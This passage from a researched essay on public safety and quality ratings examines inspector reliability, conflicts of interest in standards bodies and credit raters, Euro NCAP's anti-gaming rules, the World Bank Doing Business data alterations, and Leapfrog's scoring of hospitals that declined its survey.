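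Ofsted's result is strong, but it comes from a small and favourable sample. With only 24 schools, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 74 and 98 per cent. Ofsted was testing itself, used only its own permanent inspectors, and chose primary schools of above-average size. It also dropped one inspection because the lead inspector had influenced the other inspector, and it warned against applying the results to all short inspections.

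Agreement was lower on single lessons. In Ofsted's *Inter-rater reliability statistics from individual lesson visits by HMI and non-HMI pairs* (2019), pairs of permanent inspectors reached a kappa of 0.63 for the quality of teaching in schools but only 0.28 in colleges. Inspectors base an overall judgement on many pieces of evidence, so disagreements about single lessons can cancel out.

*Are inspectors' assessments reliable?* (Boyd, Addicott and colleagues, 2016) studied hospital inspectors at the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, while the CQC was piloting a new system. The researchers sent inspectors ten short extracts from past reports, and 286 inspectors rated each one on a four-point scale from inadequate to outstanding. The inspectors also chose which of five domains, such as safety or leadership, the evidence belonged to.

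Inspectors mostly agreed on how good or bad something was. Agreement (alpha) on the ratings was about 0.79 for individual inspectors and 0.85 for simulated groups of five. They agreed much less on which domain something was evidence for, with an alpha of 0.34 for individuals and 0.55 for groups. This matters to anyone who looks up a hospital's safety rating, because the same failing might lower the safety rating at one hospital and the responsiveness rating at another.

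Averages also hid some near-even splits between inspectors. On one extract, 51 per cent chose "requires improvement" and 48 per cent chose "good". An interviewee recalled a real dispute about a department that had had three "never events", serious accidents that proper precautions should prevent, in six months. One inspector asked how anyone could call it good. Another thought the steps it had taken since were the best they had seen. They disagreed about whether a safety rating should describe the recent past or the likely future, and more training in reading the scale would not settle that.

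The CQC test probably overstates agreement on real visits in one respect, because everyone in the test read the same text, while inspectors on a visit also choose whom to interview and what to look at. But real teams discuss their ratings, and Boyd and colleagues found some evidence that discussion helps.

Averaging over more judgements makes a score more reliable, just as including more patients does. In *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions*, a study of 20 English hospital trusts, doctors reviewed patients' case notes. Individual reviews were unreliable, but averages over 50 sets of notes were much more reliable, and about 70 per cent of the variation between trusts' averages reflected real differences between them. Yet the trusts' error rates had almost no correlation (0.17) with the same reviewers' scores for overall quality of care, so two fairly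 reliable scores can rank the same hospitals quite differently.

### What the remedies cost

A rater can withhold a score that rests on too few observations, but this often leaves blanks for small organisations, about which readers have the least information from other sources. A minimum reliability would be a better test than a minimum sample, but it would create more blanks. With a reliability threshold of 0.7, the Massachusetts insurers could not have published cost scores for 59 per cent of doctors. Pooling several years of data fills some of the blanks but makes the scores less current.

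Another remedy is to publish the uncertainty, for example as a range around each score. This is the most honest option but the hardest to read. In the worked example with 21 observations, the 95 per cent range around an average organisation's score covers the true performance of about 80 per cent of organisations. Most readers want to know which organisation to choose, and the data are too imprecise to show them. It is still better for readers to know this than to rely on a difference that isn't real.

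The rater can also test the differences itself and treat organisations as tied unless those differences are statistically significant. Adams, McGlynn and colleagues tried this on 8,689 Massachusetts doctors. The usual method put the most expensive quarter in a high-cost tier and the least expensive quarter in a low-cost tier. Using a statistical test at the 5 per cent level instead moved 29.5 per cent of the doctors to a different tier. More than half of the doctors that the usual method put in the high-cost tier could not be statistically distinguished from the average for their specialty.

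Treating organisations as tied protects them more than it protects the public. RAND calculated that, at a reliability of 0.7, a test of this kind identifies only 48 per cent of the doctors in the true top quarter, compared with 71 per cent under a simple percentile cut. The same arithmetic applies to the bottom quarter, so a rater that warned the public only when it had strong statistical evidence would miss about half of the most dangerous quarter of organisations. Adams, McGlynn and colleagues suggest a looser test as one compromise. Testing at the 20 per cent significance level raised the share of doctors outside the average tier from 25 to 42 per cent, but it also produced more false alarms. There is a good case for using the looser test in safety ratings, at least where a warning leads to an inspection before any penalty.

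Having fewer tiers leaves fewer boundaries at which an organisation can be misclassified. But it also groups very different organisations together and makes each remaining boundary matter more. The gain may also be small. When Boyd and colleagues merged "good" and "outstanding", the pair that inspectors found hardest to separate, alpha rose by 0.05, which could have been chance. The Massachusetts estimate of 22 per cent in the wrong tier came from a scheme with only two tiers.

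None of these remedies deals with unfair comparisons or debatable weights. For weights, a rater could publish the share of reasonable weightings under which each organisation keeps its grade, much as Pollock and colleagues did. This would give readers another number to understand, though a short note beside any grade that changes easily with the weights might be enough.

### Is a rough rating better than none?

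Defenders of imperfect ratings can argue that patients have to choose somehow and would otherwise rely on hearsay. The figures partly support this argument. At a reliability of 0.5, 61 per cent of the organisations with a top-quarter label deserve it, compared with 25 per cent of organisations picked at random. Real grades evidently carry some information too. *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality* compared Leapfrog grades with patient surveys at 1,390 US hospitals and found that patients' average overall rating fell from 3.34 at A hospitals to 3.12 at B and 2.77 at C, although patient satisfaction does not necessarily indicate safety.

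However, the rating's reliability matters a great deal. At the vascular surgeons' reliability of 0.05, only 36 per cent of top-quarter labels are deserved, little better than picking names at random. The two-tier cost scheme puts 22 per cent of doctors in the wrong tier, only slightly better than the roughly 25 per cent who would be misclassified if nobody got the "lower cost" label.

How reliable a score needs to be also depends on its consequences. John Adams told Medical Xpress (2010) that the cost rankings were "not reliable enough at this point" for steering patients or excluding doctors from insurance networks. He thought they might still be useful for privately warning doctors whose treatment seemed to cost more than their colleagues'. A university lecturer writing in Schools Week argued similarly that Ofsted's lowest judgements need good reliability, because they can lead to a school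 closing or its head losing their job. Patients may gain on average from following a rough rating, but the harm from a mistake falls entirely on the doctor placed in the wrong tier.

The defenders' reply is therefore strongest when a rough score is used to decide where to look next. Ofsted's short inspections worked this way. An inspector who was unsure about a school after one day called for a full inspection within 48 hours instead of lowering its grade. Of the 11 schools in the study that had a full inspection, four were still good, one was outstanding and six had declined. Inspectors gathered extra evidence on the doubtful cases, where it was most likely to change a grade. But a weak school that got through the first day would keep its good rating until the next visit, about three years later.

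## Who should set the criteria, and what must a rater disclose?

Choosing the weights for a rating means deciding what matters most. More data cannot show which weights to use, so it makes a difference who chooses them.

A rater with money at stake can choose criteria that suit it, as Cuomo feared health insurers were doing. Even a rater that gains nothing from any particular grade may prefer indicators for which it already has data, or set the weights after seeing which organisations rank highest. The rated organisations usually know the work best, but each wants to be judged on what it already does well. New York therefore required Cigna to use quality measures from a third body, the National Quality Forum.

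Letting a third body set the criteria has drawbacks too. Committees are slow, and if a committee's wording can decide whether a product sells, the companies that make the product will want seats on the committee. Companies misused such a position in two disputes that reached the US Supreme Court. Both disputes concerned safety codes, which work like a rating with two classes.

### A competitor on the boiler committee

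The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a non-profit body whose volunteers write safety codes. By 1982, 46 states had adopted its boiler code. One clause required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A newer company, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

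The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes how McDonnell & Miller responded. One of its vice presidents, John James, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer.

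Another McDonnell & Miller vice president sent the letter. ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, as they normally would, so he was answering a question he had helped write. Because he treated his reply as "unofficial", he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. He warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during a delay. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery.

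The reasoning was faulty because, as the appeals court pointed out, a delay does no harm if the device sits high enough to stop the fuel before the water reaches the limit. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction in March 1972. Its complaint went to the same subcommittee, which James now chaired. In June ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but "confirmed the intent" of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. After a newspaper article in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. It did not discover James's part in the original letter, which became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but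 before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

The jury found against ASME, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Five of the nine justices held that ASME was liable when its officials used its name to break competition law, even if they acted only for their own employers and ASME had never approved their conduct. They reasoned that making liability depend on approval would encourage standards bodies to know as little as possible about their own committees. Chief Justice Burger rejected this rule but agreed with the result because the jury had found that ASME had ratified or adopted its officials' conduct.

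Three justices dissented. Justice Powell wrote that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed the whole society to damages of three times the loss. This is a serious worry for any organisation that relies on volunteers. However, the majority noted that nobody in the case was challenging a good-faith interpretation with reasonable safety grounds. The ruling therefore gives little reason to fear punishment for an honest finding that a product is dangerous.

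The clause was sound, but Hardin's interpretation of it was biased, and the bias went uncorrected because James chaired the group that heard the complaint. A rater that takes its criteria from an independent body therefore also needs to know who decides the doubtful cases.

### A packed meeting

The second case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), was about a vote at the National Fire Protection Association, whose members come from industry, labour, universities, insurers, medicine, fire services and government. The association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law and which insurers and electrical inspectors widely treat as the standard.

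The code allowed builders to run electrical wiring through steel tubing, known as conduit. Indian Head made plastic conduit and proposed that the code allow it too. One of the association's professional panels approved the proposal, which then needed only a simple majority of the members at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest US producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and sales agents to pack the meeting with new members whose only function was to vote against plastic conduit. The proposal lost, and the association's board rejected an appeal.

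The steel companies argued, in effect, that they had followed the association's rules and were only lobbying. A jury found Allied Tube liable, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, reasoning that competition law does not punish companies for trying to influence legislation. An appeals court reversed that decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal by seven votes to two. The majority held that a private association does not become a legislature just because legislatures copy its code. Following the association's rules was not a defence in itself either, because setting standards privately is worthwhile only if there are safeguards against bias by members with a financial interest.

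The association's broad membership gave Indian Head little protection, because anyone willing to pay for enough new members could change the result of a vote. A waiting period before new members could vote, or a limit on the votes of any one industry, would have made the plan much harder to carry out.

Neither case proves that people with a stake in the outcome should stay off such committees. ASCE's *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), a commentary on Hydrolevel from the American Society of Civil Engineers, defends their participation if the committee has a balance of interests, everyone discloses their own, and everyone acts in good faith. This seems right, because a committee with no one from the boiler trade might write a worse boiler code. But disclosing an employer's name is not enough, because ASME's investigators needed to know that James had helped write the letter.

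### Who pays the rater?

Whoever pays for a rating may influence it, even when the criteria are independent. The clearest evidence comes from credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The two main US agencies changed who paid them at different times. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974.

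Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the gap between those dates as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Changes in the economy or in a company's finances are unlikely to explain S&P's rise relative to Moody's, because they should have affected both agencies' ratings.

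In an earlier summary of the work, which covered bonds issued from 1971 to 1978, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) estimated that ratings rose by an average of about 20 per cent of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. This lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars, which implies a bond of about $51 million.

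The average increase was modest, but S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose weaker credit gave the issuer more to gain from a higher rating. If S&P had become more lenient in general, or had learned more about companies once they were its clients, ratings of safer, low-fee bonds would probably have risen too. The study covers only one agency's change in who paid for its ratings, half a century ago, and it doesn't show whether the higher or lower ratings were more accurate.

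The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends payment by issuers, concluding that it gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. Its main evidence is that bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis. This shows that the agencies put bonds in roughly the right order, but not that the grades were honest, because the order would stay the same if an agency moved every bond up a grade.

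A better argument for the defenders is that the alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations make some investors hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so an investor who wants a high yield may also want an inflated rating. A rater's owners can also create a conflict. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that from 2001 to 2010 Moody's rated companies more favourably than S&P did when Moody's two largest shareholders had important investments in them.

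Raters can hardly charge readers for a public safety rating, which is useful because anyone can see it for free. That leaves governments, charities, insurers and the rated organisations to pay. Europe's car-safety raters limit the payer's influence in more detail than New York did with its ratings examiner.

### Separating money from stars at Euro NCAP

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. It is backed by a consortium of governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurers, but does not belong to any government or to the car industry. The German insurers' association joined as an affiliate member in 2020 (Euro NCAP, 2020). Motor insurers receive fewer claims when fewer people are injured on the road, so their interests are closer to the public's than those of a health insurer that ranks doctors by cost.

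Each member pays for at least one test a year, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*, and carmakers can also request and pay for tests of their own models. Euro NCAP therefore takes money from the companies it rates, as the credit agencies do, but unlike them it lets the payer decide little. The rules for 2026 are in Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025).

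| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which model to test | A member, a carmaker or a third party can nominate any new car that has no valid rating |
| Which version to test | Euro NCAP, normally the best-selling version with only its standard safety equipment |
| Which individual cars to crash | Euro NCAP, at random |
| Which laboratory to use | Usually whoever is paying, but no brand can have more than three tests in a row at one laboratory |

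A carmaker also cannot avoid a bad rating by refusing to pay, because a member can nominate the car and pay instead. About 90 per cent of new cars sold have a valid rating. By contrast, a company that sells bonds can choose which agency to hire.

The choice of laboratory is the weakest point. A laboratory that wants more business has some reason to please carmakers, and the limit of three tests reduces this incentive but does not remove it. The effect would be hard to measure, because even if cars that manufacturers paid for got more stars than cars that members paid for, the reason might be that manufacturers nominate the cars they expect to do well.

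### Pressure on the World Bank's ranking

Public funding brings a different kind of pressure, because governments do not like to look bad. From 2003 the World Bank published Doing Business, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The ranked countries were also the Bank's shareholders, and some bought advice from it. Doing Business was not a safety rating, but investigators later documented the pressure on its staff almost day by day.

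The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate how staff came to alter data in two editions. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. In 2017 the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials were complaining that China's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. The draft of the next edition ranked China 85th, because its score had improved less than the scores of countries ranked near it.

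The Doing Business team sent that version to the printer on 16 October 2017. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked for a simulation that added Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. According to the investigators, the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, took charge of the matter on 18 October. She ruled out Hong Kong's data for political reasons and asked what would happen if the team counted only the better of Beijing and Shanghai. That change would have raised other countries' rankings too.

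A small group of managers then worked with Simeon Djankov, one of the founders of Doing Business, to find data points open to "reasonable question". They altered three, on starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly a point and its rank returned to 78th, the same as the year before.

One of the three alterations gave China more credit for a law on secured loans. A manager told the investigators that this law was ideal for the purpose. Experts disagreed about its effect, so the change was defensible. No other country had the same law, so the change would not affect any other country's score. A published method could not have prevented this, because the method left room for judgement, which the managers used to reach a rank they had already chosen.

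The 2020 edition had a similar problem. Its draft list of most-improved countries ranked Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. According to the investigators, Djankov told the team to find a way to move Jordan down, and when an employee confirmed that Jordan's data were correct, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. The Bank had been selling advisory services to Saudi Arabia, and after the country's disappointing result in the previous edition, Bank staff had tried to include advice on Doing Business in those contracts.

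Georgieva, who had led the IMF since 2019, said in a statement it published (IMF, 2021) that she fundamentally disagreed with the investigation's findings about her role. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported her saying that she had asked staff to check the data but never to change the message. According to Gulf Times, she also said she had blocked the use of Hong Kong's data, and she accused Kim's office of manipulation. Kim did not respond to requests for comment. Djankov told the investigators that he did not remember the email in which he approved the changes to China's data.

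Rappler reported that Shanta Devarajan, who had helped to oversee the 2017 work, said he never felt any pressure to change China's scores and that the lawyers had used only half of what he told them. Georgieva's lawyer complained that WilmerHale had not told her she was a subject of the inquiry or let her respond to its findings, according to Lawder and Shalal. If so, the investigators denied her the same chance to reply that rated organisations ask for.

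The IMF's board reviewed the evidence and kept Kristalina Georgieva in office. It said the review had not conclusively shown that she played an improper role (Crutsinger and Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs head Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*). The US Treasury agreed there was no basis for replacing her without more direct evidence, but said the report raised legitimate concerns.

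This dispute is mainly about who was responsible. The evidence for the alterations themselves is stronger, because the Bank's own earlier review had identified the same three changes to China's data. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer, a former chief economist of the Bank and a critic of it, traces the first inquiry to complaints from whistle-blowers. Readers of the ranking did not discover the changes. The World Bank (2020) still planned to publish another edition with corrected data and ordered an outside review of the method. After the WilmerHale findings, the World Bank (2021) ended the series.

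Its successor, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. The Bank scores each country's regulations, its public services and how well both work in practice separately, and publishes the underlying data so outsiders can recalculate the scores. It publishes no overall ranking, so officials no longer have a single number to lobby over. But open data alone might not have exposed the change to China's legal rights score, since readers would have seen only the final judgement. They would also have needed a dated record of every change made after staff signed off the results, with the reason and the approver's name.

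### What ESG raters must disclose

The European Union has put many of these safeguards into law for ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Investors use these ratings to decide which shares and bonds to buy. Regulation (EU) 2024/3005, adopted in November 2024, requires companies that sell them in the EU to get authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, or to qualify through one of the regulation's routes for foreign raters.

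A rater must publish its methods, its data sources, the limits of both, and how it estimates missing data. It must say whether a grade measures the risk to the company's finances, the company's effect on the world, or both. The two can differ widely, since a profitable polluter may pose little risk to its investors. If the rater combines environmental, social and governance scores into one, it must disclose the weight of each. Subscribers and rated companies are entitled to more detail than the public.

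The regulation bars a rater from selling consultancy, credit ratings or audits through the same legal entity. This would prohibit an arrangement like the World Bank's advisory contracts, although a sister company in the same group could still sell the advice. Raters must also have a procedure for users and rated companies to complain about the data behind a rating or how the rater applied its method. Someone who did not work on the rating must investigate the complaint.

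The regulation lets raters set their own criteria, and ESMA may not interfere with their methods or with the content of a rating. Two authorised raters can therefore give the same company opposite grades. Investors who pay analysts to read the methods can cope with that better than a patient or a car buyer could.

The rules apply from 2 July 2026. Raters already working in the EU had until 2 November 2026 to apply for authorisation, and small ones can use a lighter regime for up to three years, so there has been little time to see whether the disclosures change anything. In the United Kingdom, legislation made in 2025 will bring ESG raters under Financial Conduct Authority regulation from June 2028. The authority consulted in December 2025 on rules about transparency, governance, conflicts of interest and complaints.

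### Does disclosure help organisations work to the test?

The usual objection to publishing everything is that organisations will improve their scores without becoming safer. Some do seem to learn how to please a rater. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. The advantage was larger for companies with more reason to manipulate the information they supplied or to put pressure on the agency. Investors partly recognised this and paid less for these companies' bonds, but most users of a safety rating could not do as much.

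That result is not a reason for secrecy, though, because the companies that gained had years of dealings with the agency, and hiding the criteria from the public gives such insiders a bigger advantage over newcomers. Secrecy also lets the rater change the weights after seeing the results. Early disclosure, as in Texas, prevents this but gives doctors time to prepare.

Preparing for a test is welcome if the test is close enough to the real danger. Carmakers can read Euro NCAP's protocols years before they launch a car, and a body strengthened to pass a side-impact test is also stronger in a real collision. Preparation becomes a problem when a company can improve the sample without improving the product. Auto Express' *Euro NCAP investigated 'suspicious' car parts marked 'for crash test only'* reported that Euro NCAP had found parts with this label and questioned the carmakers. One explanation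 was that their safety departments ordered the cars and used the label as a reference to keep production on schedule. Euro NCAP said its audits had never found deliberate manipulation.

Euro NCAP's rules make that kind of preparation risky. If inspectors find parts that ordinary production cars do not have, Euro NCAP tests the car again and withholds the stars until it has the new result. It also takes the test cars for the carmaker's next two models from dealers' stock, or by a similar method, at least a month after customers start to receive theirs. A carmaker that does badly can pay for a new test, but only if it fixes the fault both on the production line and in the cars it has already sold.

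Random selection lets a rater publish its criteria in full and still keep the test hard to game. Suppose a ferry rater publishes ten emergency scenarios. If it always tests the same three, a company can rehearse only those. If it draws three at random on the day, a crew that has rehearsed five of the ten has only an 8 per cent chance of having rehearsed all three. Even a crew that has rehearsed nine has a 30 per cent chance of facing the one it skipped. The easiest way to be sure of a good result is then to rehearse all ten.

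Published tests also become less informative as organisations learn to meet them. In Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025*, 118 of the 166 cars tested since 2023 (71 per cent) had five stars, and only seven had fewer than four. This may reflect real progress, but it makes the ratings less useful for choosing between cars. Euro NCAP (2025) has responded with its largest revision since 2009 and will update the tests every three years. From 2026 it also checks whether a car shows the correct speed limit on real roads, which are harder to prepare for than a test track. The European Transport Safety Council welcomed these checks in its *Euro NCAP* (2026). However, frequent revision makes ratings from different years harder to compare, because five stars now require different things in 2026 than in 2025.

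These remedies work best for things a rater can test itself. They help much less with a measure such as whether an organisation has a written safety policy, because there is only one document to inspect and the organisation can write it to match the published criteria. Nobody could check the score if the criteria were secret, so a rater would do better to publish them and find out whether staff follow the policy, as NCQA's examiners did when they visited insurers in New York.

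## May a rater mark down organisations that decline to answer?

Much of the evidence for a safety rating is in the organisations' own records, and a rater without legal powers has to ask for it. Some organisations refuse or never reply. The rater must then decide how to score the missing information, and its decision affects who answers next time.

Suppose a rater asks four ferry companies what share of their crew has completed emergency drills, and the true figures are 90, 70, 50 and 30 per cent. If the rater gives a silent company the average of those that answer, the bottom two do better by not replying, because each then gets 80. The company with 70 then gains by staying silent too, because its score rises to 90. Only the best company still answers, and the public sees four scores of 90.

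If companies that don't answer get the lowest score instead, no company gains by keeping quiet, and all but the worst gain by answering. This is the best argument for a penalty, but it holds only if answering takes no effort. A well-run company that cannot spare the staff to fill in the form will get a 30 it does not deserve. Its score then measures cooperation, and passengers who take it as a measure of safety may avoid the safest ferry.

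### Ways to treat a missing answer

A rater that replaces a missing answer with the average or the lowest score is using an assumed value, or imputation. A rater can also reuse the organisation's last known score. That score is evidence about the organisation itself, but it goes out of date, and an organisation whose standards are declining can keep a good score by no longer answering. Limiting how long an old score can be reused reduces this problem.

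A rater can also leave the missing indicator out and spread its weight over the others, as Leapfrog does for many of its measures. This has the same effect as assuming that the organisation does as well on the missing indicator as on the rest. Leaving the whole organisation ungraded requires no such assumption, but it lets a dangerous organisation avoid a bad grade by refusing to take part, even when other evidence against it is public.

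The rater can also publish the refusal separately, for example by printing "declined to report" where the score would be. Readers can then draw their own conclusions, and the organisation still has something to lose by staying silent. This works best alongside a grade based only on evidence the rater can get for every organisation.

Silence is itself a failure when an indicator measures disclosure. For example, a company that publishes no accident figures fails an indicator on whether it publishes them, and the rater does not have to guess. Using silence to score something else, such as whether nurses wash their hands, is more difficult because the rater does have to guess.

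### How Leapfrog changed its method

In autumn 2024 Leapfrog began giving hospitals that did not answer its survey the lowest score on several measures, instead of the average. Five hospitals in Palm Beach County, Florida, all belonging to Tenet Healthcare, had stopped answering the survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they sued in April 2025. After a five-day trial, Judge Donald Middlebrooks of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) ruled on 6 March 2026 that Leapfrog's treatment of them was unfair and deceptive under the state's consumer protection law.

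When a hospital did not take part in its survey, Leapfrog had no answers for 12 of its 22 measures. It could use federal data for five of them, all of which measure harm to patients, and it dropped three on leadership, feedback and nursing. The remaining four had no other source: computerised drug ordering, bar codes that match drugs to patients, doctor staffing in intensive care, and hand hygiene. The judge's order describes how Leapfrog filled these gaps before and after the change.

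| | Before autumn 2024 | From autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital with a recent score | Leapfrog reused a score from the last four rounds of grades (five for intensive care) | Leapfrog reused a score only from the last two rounds |
| Hospital with no recent score | The average of similar hospitals, except that a hospital with an intensive care unit got a low score for its staffing | The lowest score of any participating hospital: 15 for drug ordering, 25 for bar codes, 5 for intensive care and 15 for hand hygiene |

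A hospital that did not answer and had no recent scores got 60 points out of 400, with each of the four measures worth up to 100. The average participating hospital scored 362 in spring 2025. No participant had the lowest score on all four measures, so Leapfrog gave hospitals like this a worse record than any participant had.

The four measures also made up more of a non-participant's grade (31 per cent) than a participant's (24 per cent), because Leapfrog spread the weight of the three dropped measures (11 per cent) over the others in the same domain.

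Leapfrog's expert panel on the grades debated how to handle missing data, but neither the panel nor Leapfrog's board ever voted on the change. Panel member Patrick Romano wrote to Leapfrog that if it wanted to penalise non-participants, it should do so "in a clear and unmistakable manner", and he called the method it was considering a "backdoor approach". Leapfrog asked for public comments, and four of the respondents opposed a penalty. Before the trial, it also argued that it had given hospitals months of notice and had applied the change nationwide, according to WUSF's *South Florida hospitals, Leapfrog Group seek court ruling over safety grades* (2025). Notice helps hospitals that are willing to answer the survey, but it doesn't make an assumed score accurate.

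### The effect on a grade

Leapfrog's published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the assigned scores lowered a hospital's total. With the spring 2026 average and standard deviation for hand hygiene, a score of 15 has a z-score of (15 − 78.21) / 34.63, or −1.83. If the other three assigned scores were about as many standard deviations below average, the four together lowered the total by 0.31 × 1.83, or 0.57, almost the full width of the C band (0.59). The loss would be larger if hospitals differed less on the other three measures.

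At the trial, each side's expert recalculated the grades differently. Mark Rule, a consultant who testified for Leapfrog, left out the four disputed measures and moved their weight to measures with real data. Sean Nicholson, a health economist who testified for the hospitals, gave them the average score on all seven measures for which Leapfrog lacked data, including the three it had dropped.

The next table applies the three methods to invented hospitals. Each hospital is the same number of standard deviations from the national average on every measure for which Leapfrog has data, and the left-hand column gives that number. The letter grades use the spring 2026 cut points.

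| Known measures | Lowest scores assigned (Leapfrog) | Four measures left out (Rule) | Average on seven measures (Nicholson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 above average | 2.78, C | 3.50, A | 3.33, A |
| Average | 2.43, C | 3.00, B | 3.00, B |
| 0.7 below average | 1.95, D | 2.30, D | 2.55, C |
| 0.9 below average | 1.81, F | 2.10, D | 2.42, C |

The assigned scores could lower a good hospital's result by two grades. For a weak hospital, the apparent effect depends on which alternative method is used for comparison. A hospital 0.7 below average gets a D from Leapfrog and would still get a D under Rule's method, so the assigned scores seem to make no difference. It would get a C under Nicholson's method, which raises weak hospitals' scores by setting 35 per cent of the grade at the average.

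The real experts disagreed in much the same way. Rule concluded that the five hospitals' poor grades would have stayed the same, and Nicholson reached a different conclusion. Middlebrooks wrote that the trial had produced no "dispositive answer" on whether the four scores made a meaningful difference to the grades. He did not think the hospitals had to prove such a difference, because he read the law as concerned with what Leapfrog led the public to believe.

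He nevertheless thought the evidence favoured the hospitals, partly because Leapfrog could not have used Rule's method under its own rules. Those rules exclude any hospital that lacks more than six measures, and the method would have left out seven, the four plus the three Leapfrog already dropped. He also relied on the fall in the hospitals' grades after the change. That is weaker evidence, because grades can fall for other reasons and the order's text and table give different autumn 2024 grades for two of the five hospitals.

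The Leapfrog Group (2025) argued that declining its survey does not automatically lower a grade. It pointed out that 406 hospitals declined in spring 2025 and still got better grades than the five that sued. This shows that declining alone did not produce a D or an F, but it could still have lowered some grades, because a hospital that fell from an A to a C would be among the 406.

High grades were rare among hospitals that did not submit a survey. In spring 2025, two hospitals with assigned scores received an A, compared with 902 that had submitted a survey, according to an email from one of Leapfrog's scientific advisers. The penalty may explain much of the gap, but so may real differences in safety.

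### Were the silent hospitals less safe?

Leapfrog had a good reason to stop using the average. Under the old method, a hospital with poor hand hygiene could skip the survey and receive other hospitals' average score, as in the first ferry example. Middlebrooks himself called this an "understandable issue".

Leapfrog justified giving non-responding hospitals the lowest score by citing non-response bias, meaning that organisations with something to hide are less likely to answer. Alex Campione, a program manager at Leapfrog, wrote at the time that "we have to assume at some point" that hospitals that do not report probably perform poorly. This is plausible, because a hospital that would score 100 has more to gain from answering than one that would score 15.

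Federal data also gave Leapfrog reason to worry about these hospitals. Patients at all five rated communication with staff well below the national average. Delray Medical Center's rates of bloodstream infections, infections after colon surgery and sepsis after surgery were significantly worse than the national rates. Leapfrog accused the hospitals of trying to suppress information that local patients needed.

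However, those results already lower a hospital's grade through the measures of harm. Treating them as evidence of poor hand hygiene too would count them twice, unless Leapfrog could show that one predicts the other. The judge found that neither Leapfrog nor its expert on the subject had done any analysis to support that link.

The evidence on the four measures themselves suggested otherwise, although it was old. When the five hospitals last took part, in 2021, they scored 370 out of 400, slightly more than the average participant in 2025. Their chief executives testified that they still followed the relevant practices, but they had an obvious interest in saying so, and standards could have slipped in five years.

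The hospitals may also have declined simply because the survey takes a lot of work. Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, testified that it takes two weeks of staff time, and Campione said it needs "a tremendous amount of resources". The judge considered this enough to explain why a hospital might decline. It is a less convincing explanation for why the five hospitals kept refusing after the dispute began. They later asked the court to make Leapfrog pay $10.5 million of their legal costs, far more than two weeks of staff time would cost, so by then they were probably refusing on principle or for some other reason.

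Even if hospitals that decline to answer are worse on average, the lowest possible score is a poor estimate for most of them. By 2025, 90 per cent of hospitals met Leapfrog's standard for computerised drug ordering and 93 per cent met its standard for bar codes, according to The Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026). Even if non-response bias were so strong that only half of the hospitals that declined met these standards, a score of 15 or 25 would be badly wrong for that half.

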